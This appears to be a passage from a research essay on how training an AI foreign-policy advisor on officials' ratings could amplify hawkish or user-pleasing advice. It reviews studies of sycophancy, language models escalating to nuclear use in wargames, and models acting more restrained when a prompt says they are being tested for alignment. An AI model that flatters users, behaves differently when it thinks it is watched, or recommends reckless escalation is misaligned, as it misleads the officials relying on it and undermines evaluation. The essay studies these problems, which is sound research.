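With *w* at 0.2, training makes the advisor less hawkish than it was at the start, but at β = 5 it would still recommend pressure more than twice as often as it would have if the officials had ignored politics. A developer who compared the model only before and after training might miss this distortion and conclude that the officials' ratings had done no harm. To measure it, the developer would need to compare the advisor with a model trained on ratings without the political penalty, and such a model may not exist.

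The raters' choices alone can't reveal the distortion, as the model of a single rating showed. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that choices can show how much more one rater favours a feature than another does, but not how much all of them favour it for reasons unrelated to quality.

Checking whether raters agree with each other doesn't reveal a shared bias either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this point in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* about raters who work under the same stressful conditions and may drift in the same direction. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it but reports no measurements. Its statistical argument also applies to officials who face the same political penalty, since their agreement would look like evidence of reliable ratings.

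### Matching the official's stance or favouring hawkish advice

Shapira and colleagues analyse a bias towards answers that endorse whatever stance the user has signalled. They stress that this bias doesn't favour either side of a debate and can appear when people with opposite views ask questions. They suspect it is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answers. A general hawkish tilt, by contrast, would favour Memo A whatever the official thought.

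To separate the two distortions, let *h* be the extra reward for a hawkish recommendation and *a* the extra reward for agreeing with the official. If the two add up, the reward gap is *h* + *a* for a hawkish official, *h* − *a* for a dovish one, and *h* for one who states no view.

A gap of 0.4 with a hawkish official could come entirely from *a*, entirely from *h*, or from both. The table shows the share of hawkish memos each official would receive at β = 5, assuming the advisor started at 30% for all.

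| Source of the 0.4 gap | Hawkish official | Official with no stated view | Dovish official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only (*a* = 0.4) | 76% | 30% | 5% |
| Half each (*h* = *a* = 0.2) | 76% | 54% | 30% |
| Hawkish recommendation only (*h* = 0.4) | 76% | 76% | 76% |

A developer who tested the advisor only with hawkish officials would see 76% in every case, but could distinguish the cases by testing it with a dovish official. In this simple model, *h* is the average of the two officials' reward gaps and *a* is half the difference between them.

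An advisor that matches stances would confirm what each official already believes, so the defence and foreign ministries might receive opposite memos about the same frigate. Officials who compared the memos would notice the contradiction. They would find no such contradiction with an advisor that leaned hawkish with everyone, because even a dovish official would get the same hawkish recommendation.

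There is more evidence for stance-matching. In several datasets, raters reward agreement, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the size and even the direction of this effect vary with the kind of claim and the rating procedure. A single value of *a* is therefore a simplification. Nobody appears to have measured *h* among officials.

A real test would have to measure the base policy separately for each official, because many models side with the user even before preference training. It would also have to separate the effect of an official's opinion from the effect of their job. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) made a similar separation for left-wing and right-wing politics in the United States in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They gave 13 models short news items based on 450 policy dilemmas in five areas, including diplomacy. Sometimes they added a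 first-person opinion, a description of the user's political group, or both. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, then scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

Across the 13 models, those most sensitive to a user's identity tended to be the least sensitive to the user's stated opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76). When the user gave only an opinion, Llama 3.3 70B's answers to right-leaning and left-leaning users were 10.3 points apart, while Qwen3 32B's were 1.1 points apart. Kimi K2.5 moved away from the stated opinion but was the model most affected by the user's identity alone.

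Running the test with a dovish admiral could give a misleading result. When Fu and colleagues described a user as a committed conservative but gave that user a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B both moved almost 7 points to the right. An advisor might likewise send a dovish admiral hawkish memos because it associates admirals with hawkishness, which would look like a general hawkish tilt. Repeating the question with the opinion but without the rank would distinguish this stereotyping from a general tilt.

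Fu and colleagues measured finished models, so their results don't show whether raters caused these reactions. Their automated scores are also uncertain. They correlated only moderately (0.63) with human scores on a sample of 100 answers to users who had given both an identity and an opinion.

### Testing the theorem on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour wrong answers. They took factual questions with known answers and added pressure from the user. In some versions the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others the user objected to the model's first reply. For each question they generated 64 answers that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

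The answers that endorsed the mistake had a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. On the rest, the corrections scored higher, so the theory predicts that training would usually make the model less sycophantic there. The percentage was similar across three reward models of very different sizes, all much smaller than those used for many commercial systems.

Part of the gap may be due to tone. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by giving a model different instructions, and they acknowledge that the agreeing answers may have sounded more encouraging or assertive. They didn't control for length or sentiment. A reward model that gives lower scores to hedged answers could therefore have scored some wrong answers higher because they were worded more firmly.

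The researchers then tested whether these gaps predicted behaviour. They used best-of-*N* selection, in which a model writes *N* answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As *N* increased, sycophancy rose on questions where the wrong answers had the higher average reward and fell on the rest. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

The best-of-*N* result is good evidence that the gap a reward model shows on one model's answers predicts which answers it will select from another model. The result is weaker evidence about the rest of the chain, because the researchers used the same reward model to sort the questions and to select the answers. They also didn't vary the human ratings, so the experiment can't show that biased raters caused the gaps.

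Best-of-*N* selection could distort advice without further training. Suppose an agency's system drafted five memos about the frigate and showed the official only the one with the highest reward. If all hawkish memos earned the same reward and all other memos earned the same lower reward, the system would choose a hawkish memo whenever it had drafted at least one. With a 30% chance of each draft being hawkish, the official would see a hawkish memo 1 − 0.7^5 = 83% of the time. This would be true whether the reward gap was 0.4 or 0.01, because the selection depends only on which memo scores higher.

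Ferrara and colleagues tested the link between raters and behaviour more directly by planting a bias. They added signatures to the answers in a public dataset, then simulated 60 raters, most of whom favoured answers signed with certain names. One planted preference was for names common among Black Americans, although a third of the raters had the opposite preference. Answers signed with those names won about 67% of comparisons with otherwise identical answers.

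After preference training, a small model and a larger one each used these names about 99% of the time, up from about 52%. By the formula above, this corresponds to a β of roughly 6 to 7, so β = 5 isn't extreme. The result also suggests that a dovish minority among the raters would offer limited protection. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that, when groups of raters disagree, standard preference training can amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude.

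But a name at the end of an answer is unusually easy to learn and has nothing to do with the rest of the text. With 227 real raters, the results were mixed. Longer answers and answers with formatting, such as headings and bullet points, each won about 73% of the relevant comparisons. After training, the small model's answers grew by a third, from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words). The share with formatting rose only from 58% to 62%, within the margin of error, whereas the simple formula predicts about 79% even at β = 1.

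Raters may have preferred formatted answers partly because they were longer, so training could have satisfied them by making answers longer. Raters could likewise prefer hawkish memos because they sound firm, and training might then mainly change the advisor's tone. A 60% preference for hawkish memos therefore doesn't necessarily make hawkish recommendations more common, even under strong optimisation.

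### Where the prediction breaks down

The theorem is exact for the idealised training problem, but concluding that raters' choices will make an advisor more hawkish requires further assumptions. One is that the base policy's answers vary in how hawkish they are. For a yes-or-no feature, training changes its frequency in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the frequency before training. This product is 0.21 at *p* = 0.3 and about 0.01 at *p* = 0.01.

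If the advisor recommended pressure in only 1% of its memos, a reward gap of 0.4 would raise that to 7% at β = 5, compared with the rise from 30% to 76% in the original example. If it never recommended pressure, training would have nothing to amplify. A low starting rate limits the effect of good preferences as well as bad ones. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* describes an extreme form of this effect, "preference collapse", in which a very one-sided base policy leads the trained model to discard minority opinions. The paper reports this in experiments on two models.

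Training should therefore amplify the preference most on questions where the base policy is divided. If an advisor almost always rejects a nuclear strike, that advice might barely change, while its more divided advice on naval patrols could shift a lot. Political pressure also changes officials' choices most when the memos are close in quality. If the advisor is divided because a question is difficult, both effects would be strongest on the same questions.

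Another assumption is that all hawkish memos have equal rewards. Suppose instead that nine in ten are sober and beat restrained memos 60% of the time, while the tenth recommends ramming the frigate and loses 99% of the time. Hawkish memos would still win 54% of mixed pairs. But winning 60% of the time corresponds to a reward about 0.4 above that of restrained memos, and losing 99% of the time corresponds to a reward about 4.6 below it, so the average reward gap would be 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 4.6 = −0.1.

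Shapira and colleagues prove that rare but strong objections can outweigh many mild preferences and make the average gap negative. Under very weak optimisation, the average gap determines the direction of change, so the advisor would become slightly less hawkish.

The protection disappears as optimisation gets stronger. At β = 5, training would almost eliminate the memos about ramming, but each sober hawkish memo would still have a weight of 7.39. Hawkish memos would make up 74% of the total, almost the same share as before. The officials' strong objections would teach the advisor to avoid reckless advice without making it less hawkish overall.

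Unusually good restrained memos could have a much larger effect. In the earlier case, every hawkish memo had a reward of 0.4. If one restrained memo in twenty had a reward of 2, it would beat a hawkish memo about 83% of the time. At β = 1, training would still raise the share of hawkish memos from 30% to 33%, but at β = 5 the outstanding restrained memos would have such large weights that the hawkish share would fall below 1%.

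Shapira and colleagues give a similar example of a reversal under strong optimisation. Outstanding hawkish memos would have the opposite effect, so variation in quality doesn't favour restraint in general. The 76% figure still holds if quality varies by the same amount in both groups and the hawkish rewards are 0.4 higher throughout. With real memos, a developer would have to compare the best of each kind as well as the averages.

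The reward model may also misrepresent the officials' preferences. A single score per memo can't match the choices of an official who prefers a second warship to talks, talks to a trade embargo, and an embargo to a second warship. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' choices favour agreement by an average log-odds of 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model favours correction by about 0.07.

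They also prove that a strong enough preference produces a positive reward gap despite this kind of error. If all the choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average log-odds of 0.4 guarantees a positive gap as long as the reward model's predictions are off by less than 3.6 percentage points on average. With larger errors, the gap may still be positive, but this is no longer guaranteed. A developer can instead measure the gap directly by scoring a large batch of hawkish and restrained memos with the finished reward model.

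## What language models recommend in crises, and what human feedback has done to it

Developers have trained today's models on human feedback, mostly from crowdworkers and ordinary users as far as is publicly known. The best-known comparison suggests that such feedback can favour restraint. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in a wargame, and the only one not trained on human feedback launched by far the most nuclear strikes.

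### A wargame with and without human feedback

Each simulation had eight invented nations, all run by the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations per model from each of three starting points (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack). They gave every action a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, and added up each nation's scores for the day. The table shows the results from the neutral start.

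| Model | Human-feedback training | Violent non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base | No | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
| Llama-2-Chat | Yes | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0% | 0% | 9.78 |
| Claude 2.0 | Yes | 0.03% | 0% | 4.79 |

GPT-4-Base was the most violent model, but GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher average score. A nation's daily score adds up everything it did that day, so a large number of mild actions can produce a high score, and GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions as GPT-4-Base. By my calculation from the published counts, nuclear strikes account for more than half of GPT-4-Base's score and about 3% of GPT-3.5's.

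The closest match in the table is between GPT-4-Base and GPT-4, which presumably began as the same kind of network. Comparing them still doesn't isolate the effect of raters, because GPT-4-Base had also never learned to follow instructions. It once justified a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." An agent choosing at random from 27 actions would pick any given one about 3.7% of the time, so confusion alone could produce a good part of the base model's 7.08%. The researchers also left the history of past actions out of the base model's prompts because that model could take in less text, although their checks suggested that changes to the prompts made little difference.

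Learning to follow instructions may explain most of the gap. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model that by their account had no reinforcement learning from human feedback. They expected it to escalate faster than the models in the original study, but its average score was 6.37, below GPT-4's. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.25% of its actions, close to GPT-3.5's share. The two studies used different models and slightly different set-ups, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a model can be fairly restrained in this game without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

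The other four models, all trained with human feedback, also differed widely. GPT-3.5's average score was more than four times Llama-2-Chat's. In simulations that began with an invasion, violent non-nuclear actions made up 4.81% of Llama-2-Chat's actions, not far below the base model's 6.36%.

If raters did make these models more restrained, the instructions the raters received may have mattered more than their views on foreign policy. Rivera and colleagues note that developers trained the four models partly to be less harmful. A crowdworker told to reject harmful answers would reject one that recommended a nuclear strike, whether they would have preferred Memo A or Memo B. The wargame is therefore some evidence that ordinary feedback can make models less prone to extreme violence, but very weak evidence that officials would reward restraint in a dispute over a frigate.

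### Models that play leaders

Human feedback hasn't made newer models reliably restrained either. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of the actions were concessions, and no model chose one, even when losing. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

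Payne suggests that the models may have failed to make concessions because training makes escalation easier to learn than giving in, or because they treat any concession as ruinous to a leader's reputation. Claude's written reasoning sometimes supports the second explanation, as when it wrote, "I cannot afford to appear weak in the face of nuclear pressure". That resembles the penalty for appearing weak, except that the audience was mainly other states. Claude could have picked up this way of arguing from books on strategy, so an advisor that wrote the same sentence in a memo need not have learned it from officials' ratings.

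GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Payne's scale puts nuclear signalling at 125, tactical nuclear use at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. The median of GPT-5.2's highest actions was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, but only because the simulation's random accidents raised a lower choice to the maximum.

Payne suggests that human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He acknowledges he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. He had no copy of the model from before that training, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. Claude peaked at around 850 with or without a deadline, so if feedback caused GPT-5.2's caution, it didn't have the same effect on every model.

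Models that play leaders also respond to domestic politics. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) told 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, that they led a country and asked how willing they were to order a full-scale war, from 0 to 100. He set each of five factors in the war to high or low. High domestic support raised willingness by 0.60 standard deviations and a high chance of success raised it by 1.14, while high civilian casualties lowered it by 0.81. An earlier experiment, *The Prompt War* (2025), ran 640 scenarios 100 times each and found that domestic support and the chance of success were the strongest predictors of a decision to intervene.

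These models gave weight to public support before any official had rated their advice. If an advisor does the same, its base policy already contains some of the political pressure represented by *w* in the earlier model of a rating, and officials' ratings would add to it. But the models were answering as a leader, whose job includes keeping the public's support. Popular support for a war also differs from punishment for avoiding one. Neither experiment tested whether a model would consider public support when asked for a purely strategic assessment.

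Comparisons with people could show whether models are more hawkish than the officials they would advise, but the closest recent study used students. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) gave six models the briefings and options from four simulations that groups of students had already played at US universities. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54% of first-round decisions and 16 to 33% of second-round decisions. Part of that drop may have occurred because the wildfire scenario, which had the highest agreement, had no second round.

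Both models and students chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models' explanations mostly stressed cooperation, stability and reducing risk. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a starker mismatch in a simulated dispute over Greenland, where Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, reached the highest escalation score while justifying its actions in legal and institutional language. A rater who judged such advice by its tone could approve a hawkish recommendation because it sounded moderate.

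### Models that advise governments

A model playing a leader may be predicting what a leader would do, while an advisor has to say what the leader should do and does not make the decision. None of these studies gave a model the same crisis in both roles, so it is unclear how well wargame results apply to advice.

The first large test of models' recommendations came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used 400 expert-written scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void, and the model can recommend that the country accept the existing border or send troops into the disputed area. The researchers put different countries into the same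 scenarios to produce 66,473 questions.

In the *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B gave significantly more escalatory recommendations than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The version published in May 2026 (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) added DeepSeek V3, which joined the more escalatory group. All these models had some training as assistants, so that training alone doesn't determine how hawkish a model's advice will be. The benchmark can't show which part of each developer's method caused the differences.

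The 2025 version also found that models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. An American official could therefore get more hawkish advice than a Chinese official who asked the same question, even if neither had rated a memo. A developer that tested an advisor only on American cases might wrongly attribute the extra hawkishness to its raters.

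The same two organisations found a different pattern when they tested newer models on nuclear questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested which courses of action eight models recommended in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers asked every question five times with the options in random order and collected about 380,000 answers. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 10% of escalation answers when advising the United States and 31% when advising North Korea. The researchers point out that such differences may be strategically appropriate, since some countries' official policies rely more on nuclear threats.

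The rate also varied by model, from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model recommended actual nuclear use less than 2% of the time. How often a model recommended escalation didn't predict its other advice. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it recommended refusing arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven. Hawkish advice can mean military pressure or a refusal to compromise, so a test that covers only military pressure could miss advice against compromise.

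The models often contradicted themselves. All five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, 78% of nuclear recommendations were on questions where it also gave a non-nuclear answer.

This inconsistency matters for the amplification theorem because preference training has the most effect where a model's answers are already divided. If an agency tuned a commercial model on its own officials' ratings, that model would be the base policy. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but only in 58% of its answers, and the other 42% recommended at least a threat of force. If officials' ratings gave those answers the 0.4 reward advantage used in the earlier examples, their share would rise to 84% at β = 5.

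That calculation assumes that officials would reward nuclear threats as much as conventional ones, which is unlikely. The starting figure also depends on the test, since four of the five options involved threatening or using force. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions and reran them, models chose it 19% of the time. Across all the topics, models typically used it to combine listed options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

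The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models are more hawkish than officials. It also can't measure whether they side with the person asking, because the arms-control questions always include a local official's opinion, with no versions that leave it out to show how much it changed the answer.

### How far wording moves recommendations

Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's recommendations as much as switching models. Elbaum and Panter added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear strikes. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, cut the score by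 48% without any change to the prompt.

A prompt can have such an effect without mentioning de-escalation. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 points out of 100. All 20 models became less willing, and the effect of domestic support halved. Anyone using a crisis benchmark as a release check would need to make sure the advisor didn't behave better merely because the prompt looked like a test.

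Changing the language can also affect what models recommend. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country in the last round of a game. The country had nuclear weapons and its rival had none, so a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win, without mentioning civilians or ethics, and ran each version 30 times.

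| Advised country's position | Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommends a launch: English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level with its rival | 93% | 17% |
| Winning comfortably | 40% | 0% |

To find out why, Touchent took the case in which the country was already winning and told Claude which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Claude recommended a launch in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral harms that the prompt had left out. Adding the instruction to reason in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%, so even one sentence about how to think can greatly change the advice.

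The effect was not universal. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs in every language. In the nuclear benchmark, added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased nuclear recommendations for only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, by contrast, reports that all eight of its models escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion.

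GPT-5.2 took part in several of these studies, which makes it possible to compare one model across very different set-ups.

| Set-up | GPT-5.2's role | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent's game | Advisor | Recommended in 93–100% of runs |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Leader | Tactical weapons or worse in every game |
| Payne's games without a deadline | Leader | Tactical weapons or worse in 17% of games |
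| Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark | Advisor | Recommended in under 2% of escalation answers |

The percentages aren't fully comparable, because a game offers many chances to use a weapon and a benchmark question offers only one. Even so, calling GPT-5.2 hawkish or restrained would make little sense without describing the situation. The percentages differ most between the two advisory set-ups, so the difference between advising and playing a leader can't explain the pattern by itself.

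Comparing a model before and after training on officials' ratings therefore can't isolate the effect of those ratings if the prompt changes too. A new standing instruction could hide a hawkish tilt learned from raters, or produce a similar tilt in a model that no official had rated. The results also suggest a simple partial remedy, which is for an agency to instruct its advisor to consider de-escalation in every memo. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would still work on a model whose training had rewarded hawkish advice.

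### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed the raters and kept everything else the same. A useful first step would be to run crisis scenarios on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, open models whose developers released copies from each stage of training. Comparing the copies from just before and just after preference training would avoid the main flaw in the GPT-4-Base comparison, because both copies can follow instructions. The test could use the code published by Rivera and colleagues and the nuclear scenarios published by Jensen and colleagues. It would show how ordinary preference training changes crisis advice, but not how training on officials' approval would change it.

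A direct test would start with three identical copies of one model. The first would get no further training. The second would learn from serving officials' choices between pairs of memos, and the third from the choices of equally knowledgeable people outside government who compared the same pairs. The instructions, number of ratings, training method and optimisation pressure would have to be the same for both. All three copies would then write memos on new crises, and judges would classify each memo as hawkish or restrained without knowing which copy wrote it. No published experiment of this kind appears to exist.

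The third copy is necessary because officials' ratings could make an advisor less hawkish than it was at the start but still more hawkish than other raters would have made it. An experiment with only the first two copies would not detect this.

The new crises should vary which country asks, how the question is worded and whether the official states an opinion. All three copies should be given the same crises in the same words. Some officials should want calm and others a harder line, so that the researchers can distinguish a general hawkish tilt from agreement with the user. They should also train each copy several times, because two training runs on the same ratings can produce somewhat different models.

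The number of memos needed depends on the size of the effect. By a standard calculation, an experiment would need about 150 independent memos from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 39% and 24% hawkish advice, and about 1,900 to detect a difference between 28% and 24%. Repeated answers to the same question provide less information than answers to new ones, so detecting the smaller difference would require a large set of scenarios.

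Collecting the ratings would probably be harder. If comparing two memos took five minutes, 3,000 comparisons would take 250 hours, or five hours from each of 50 officials. A ministry could spare that much of its officials' time, but it might not want to publish the result.

A clear difference between the second and third copies could have causes other than the penalty for appearing weak. Officials may know more about the rival, or may have been more hawkish before they took the job. To isolate the penalty's effect, the researchers would have to tell only a random half of the officials that their superiors would see the ratings, then train a separate copy on each half's choices.

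## Changing who rates, what they see and who learns of it

An agency could change how it collects ratings without waiting for that experiment, by choosing different raters, showing them something different, or limiting who learns what they chose. Each change targets a different step between the penalty for appearing weak and the advisor's memos. Nobody appears to have tried any of them on officials who rate AI advice.

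### Separating the person who asks from the person who rates

In the frigate case, the official who typed the question also chose between the two memos. The agency could instead have a different official choose. This would mainly affect the reward for agreeing with the person who asked.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters may reward agreement. A rater may find the agreeing answer more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief, or may prefer the answer that matches their own belief, which the researchers call self-agreement. When users rate the answers to their own questions, self-agreement always favours the answer that sides with them, but a separate rater will sometimes disagree with the user. The researchers therefore conjecture, but did not test, that training on askers' own ratings produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than training on other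 people's ratings.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal advice, suggests another reason to expect the same result. Participants chose between AI response styles, and most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. Someone rating a stranger's conversation would get little of that feeling, and an official asking about a frigate may not be looking for it.

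The differences that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found between datasets can't settle whether it matters who asked, because the rating procedures differ in other ways too. Raters showed the least preference for agreement in Community Alignment, but according to *PLURAL* (2026), that dataset contains both prompts the raters wrote and prompts prepared in advance, so it isn't a clear case of people rating answers to someone else's questions. Comparing the two kinds of prompt would be a quick check, but raters were meant to write about things that mattered to them, so the topics would differ too. A better test would show new raters the answers to the prompts that the original raters wrote, and count how often they still preferred the answer that agreed with the prompt's writer.

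Even if the conjecture is right, separating the roles wouldn't remove a general hawkish tilt. Suppose again that seven in ten officials want a harder line and each picks the memo that matches their opinion. The table shows how often the hawkish memo wins.

| Who rates the memos | Asker wants a harder line | Asker wants calm | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asker | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Another official, chosen at random | 70% | 70% | 70% |

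The memo that agrees with the asker now wins 58% of the time instead of always, so the ratings reward sycophancy much less. But the hawkish memo still wins 70% of all comparisons, and it now usually wins even when the asker wanted restraint. If askers state their opinions, an advisor trained on their own ratings could learn to give conciliatory officials restrained memos, while one trained on other people's ratings would learn to give them hawkish memos. An agency that separated the roles without changing the pool of raters could therefore replace sycophancy with a hawkish bias that is harder to notice.

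The separate rater may also lack context. If the asker knows that the only spare warship is in dry dock, a rater who doesn't know this could choose a useless memo. The agency would have to give the rater the relevant facts without the asker's opinions, and the two are often in the same sentence.

### Mixing officials with other raters

A mixed panel combines officials with people who know the subject but have no reason to look strong, such as academics or analysts outside government. Officials can go on rating as before, because the other raters dilute the effect of officials' political concerns on the ratings used to train the reward model.

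In the running example, officials pick the hawkish memo in 60% of mixed pairs, while raters who agree with them on the merits but don't care about looking strong pick it in 43%. If a quarter of the ratings come from officials, the hawkish memo wins

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 43% = 47%

of mixed pairs. The log-odds are then about −0.12, and at β = 5 the advisor would recommend pressure in 19% of its memos. The table gives the results for other panels, with the advisor starting at 30% each time.

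| Officials' share of ratings | Hawkish memo wins | Hawkish memos at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 9% |
| 25% | 47% | 19% |
| 50% | 51% | 35% |
| 75% | 56% | 57% |
| 100% | 60% | 76% |

The panel's preference changes by only 17 percentage points from top to bottom, while the advisor's recommendations change by 67. Small changes in the panel therefore have a large effect on the advice. They could easily happen by accident, for instance if the officials were keener than the academics and each rated three times as many memos.

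Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend using representative pools of raters and checking that the data don't reward agreement where a correction is needed. They base this on differences between existing datasets and did not run an experiment that changed only the raters.

Replacing some officials with other raters loses expertise. Suppose every hawkish memo relies on the warship in dry dock. Officials know the ship is unavailable and pick such a memo only 9% of the time, even though they want to look strong. The other raters don't know and choose at random. A panel with one quarter officials would then pick the hawkish memo 40% of the time, and at β = 5 the advisor would still recommend the ship in 5% of its memos. Training on the officials alone would almost eliminate the mistake. Retired officers might notice it too, but they may also keep the habits they formed in office.

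The other raters will have biases too, and training will also magnify those. If they disliked military force so much that they picked the hawkish memo only 27% of the time, the mixed panel would pick it 35% of the time and the advisor would recommend pressure in 2% of its memos. This would be no improvement if sending a second warship would sometimes have prevented the next collision. Outside raters may also like agreement and dislike hedging, as crowdworkers do.

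Having both groups rate some of the same pairs would at least show where they disagree. Community Alignment, a public dataset, includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people rated, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes it as the first preference dataset with such overlap. In the example, the two groups' log-odds would differ by 0.7, the weight officials give to looking strong. With real raters, the gap would also reflect differences in knowledge and selection. An agency could have specialists examine the pairs on which the groups disagree instead of averaging the two groups' ratings.

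### Keeping ratings confidential

If ratings were confidential, officials' superiors, colleagues and the press would not learn who chose which memo. This is meant to reduce the influence of the domestic penalty on officials' ratings.

The best available evidence suggests that confidentiality would help only in part. Israeli legislators' support for force shifted with public opinion even after researchers had promised them full anonymity. If secrecy halved the weight officials put on looking strong, from 0.7 to 0.35, the advisor would recommend pressure in 35% of its memos at β = 5, down from 76%. The rate would be 9% if officials ignored politics.

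Confidentiality also conflicts with the duty to keep records. In the United States, the Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve records of their decisions, and the Freedom of Information Act lets outsiders request them. Ratings that shape the advice a government receives may well count as such records. If advice from an AI trained on officials' choices helped to start a war, a legislative committee should be able to use those ratings to find out how the AI came to give it.

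One compromise is to keep every rating but store the raters' names separately. The developer and the official's superiors would see only a code number for each rater, and a records office or inspector general would keep the list matching codes to names. A committee could then learn how often each department's staff preferred hawkish memos, but it would need a stronger reason to ask for a name. The department figures would give the committee most of what it needs to judge the advisor, because one person's rating hardly affects a reward model trained on thousands of them.

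The protection is weak in small offices. If only five people handle naval incidents, the wording of a question may reveal who rated the answers. Officials also have to believe the promise, and a single leak could persuade them that someone will eventually read their ratings. But an official who does believe it, and expects never to have to explain a choice, may not bother to read both memos.

### Giving officials a respectable reason

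If ratings must stay on the record, an agency could instead make the restrained choice easier to defend. *Justifying Dissent* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people voice stigmatised opinions more readily when they can cite a good reason.

Their participants were mostly American Democrats who opposed the movement to defund the police, a view that could make them look racially intolerant to other liberals. They read a newspaper article by a Princeton criminologist, who argued that more policing reduces violent crime. They then joined a campaign against defunding and decided whether to post a tweet about it. The tweet mentioned either that they had seen the article before joining or that they had seen it after, in which case it couldn't have been their reason for joining. Both versions were true because everyone saw the article twice.

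Across two rounds with 1,058 people, 66% agreed to post the first version and 55% the second. Since everyone had read the same article, persuasion can't explain the gap. The wording made no clear difference when the researchers repeated the test with less stigmatized causes, such as one about rainforests.

The reason also changed how other people reacted. Participants could deny a $1 bonus to someone who had posted the tweet, and 47% did so if the article came after joining. The share was 7 percentage points lower if the article came before. A similar experiment with conservatives who supported deporting illegal immigrants found a 17-point increase in willingness to post.

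In the frigate case, the agency could have its naval staff write a short assessment of the risks of both responses. The official would read it before comparing the memos, and the system would record that they had read it first. An official who chose Memo B could later point to the assessment if anyone called the choice soft. Like confidentiality, this design helps protect officials who choose restraint, but it does so without hiding their choice.

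The gap between 55% and 66% equals about 0.46 on the scale used for the weight on looking strong. Subtracting that from the 0.7 in the example would be a mistake, because a tweet goes to everyone a person knows online, while few people will ever look up a rating. The participants had also already joined the campaign, so the experiment shows how to get people to express an opinion they hold. It gives no reason to think that an official who sincerely finds Memo B weak would rate it higher.

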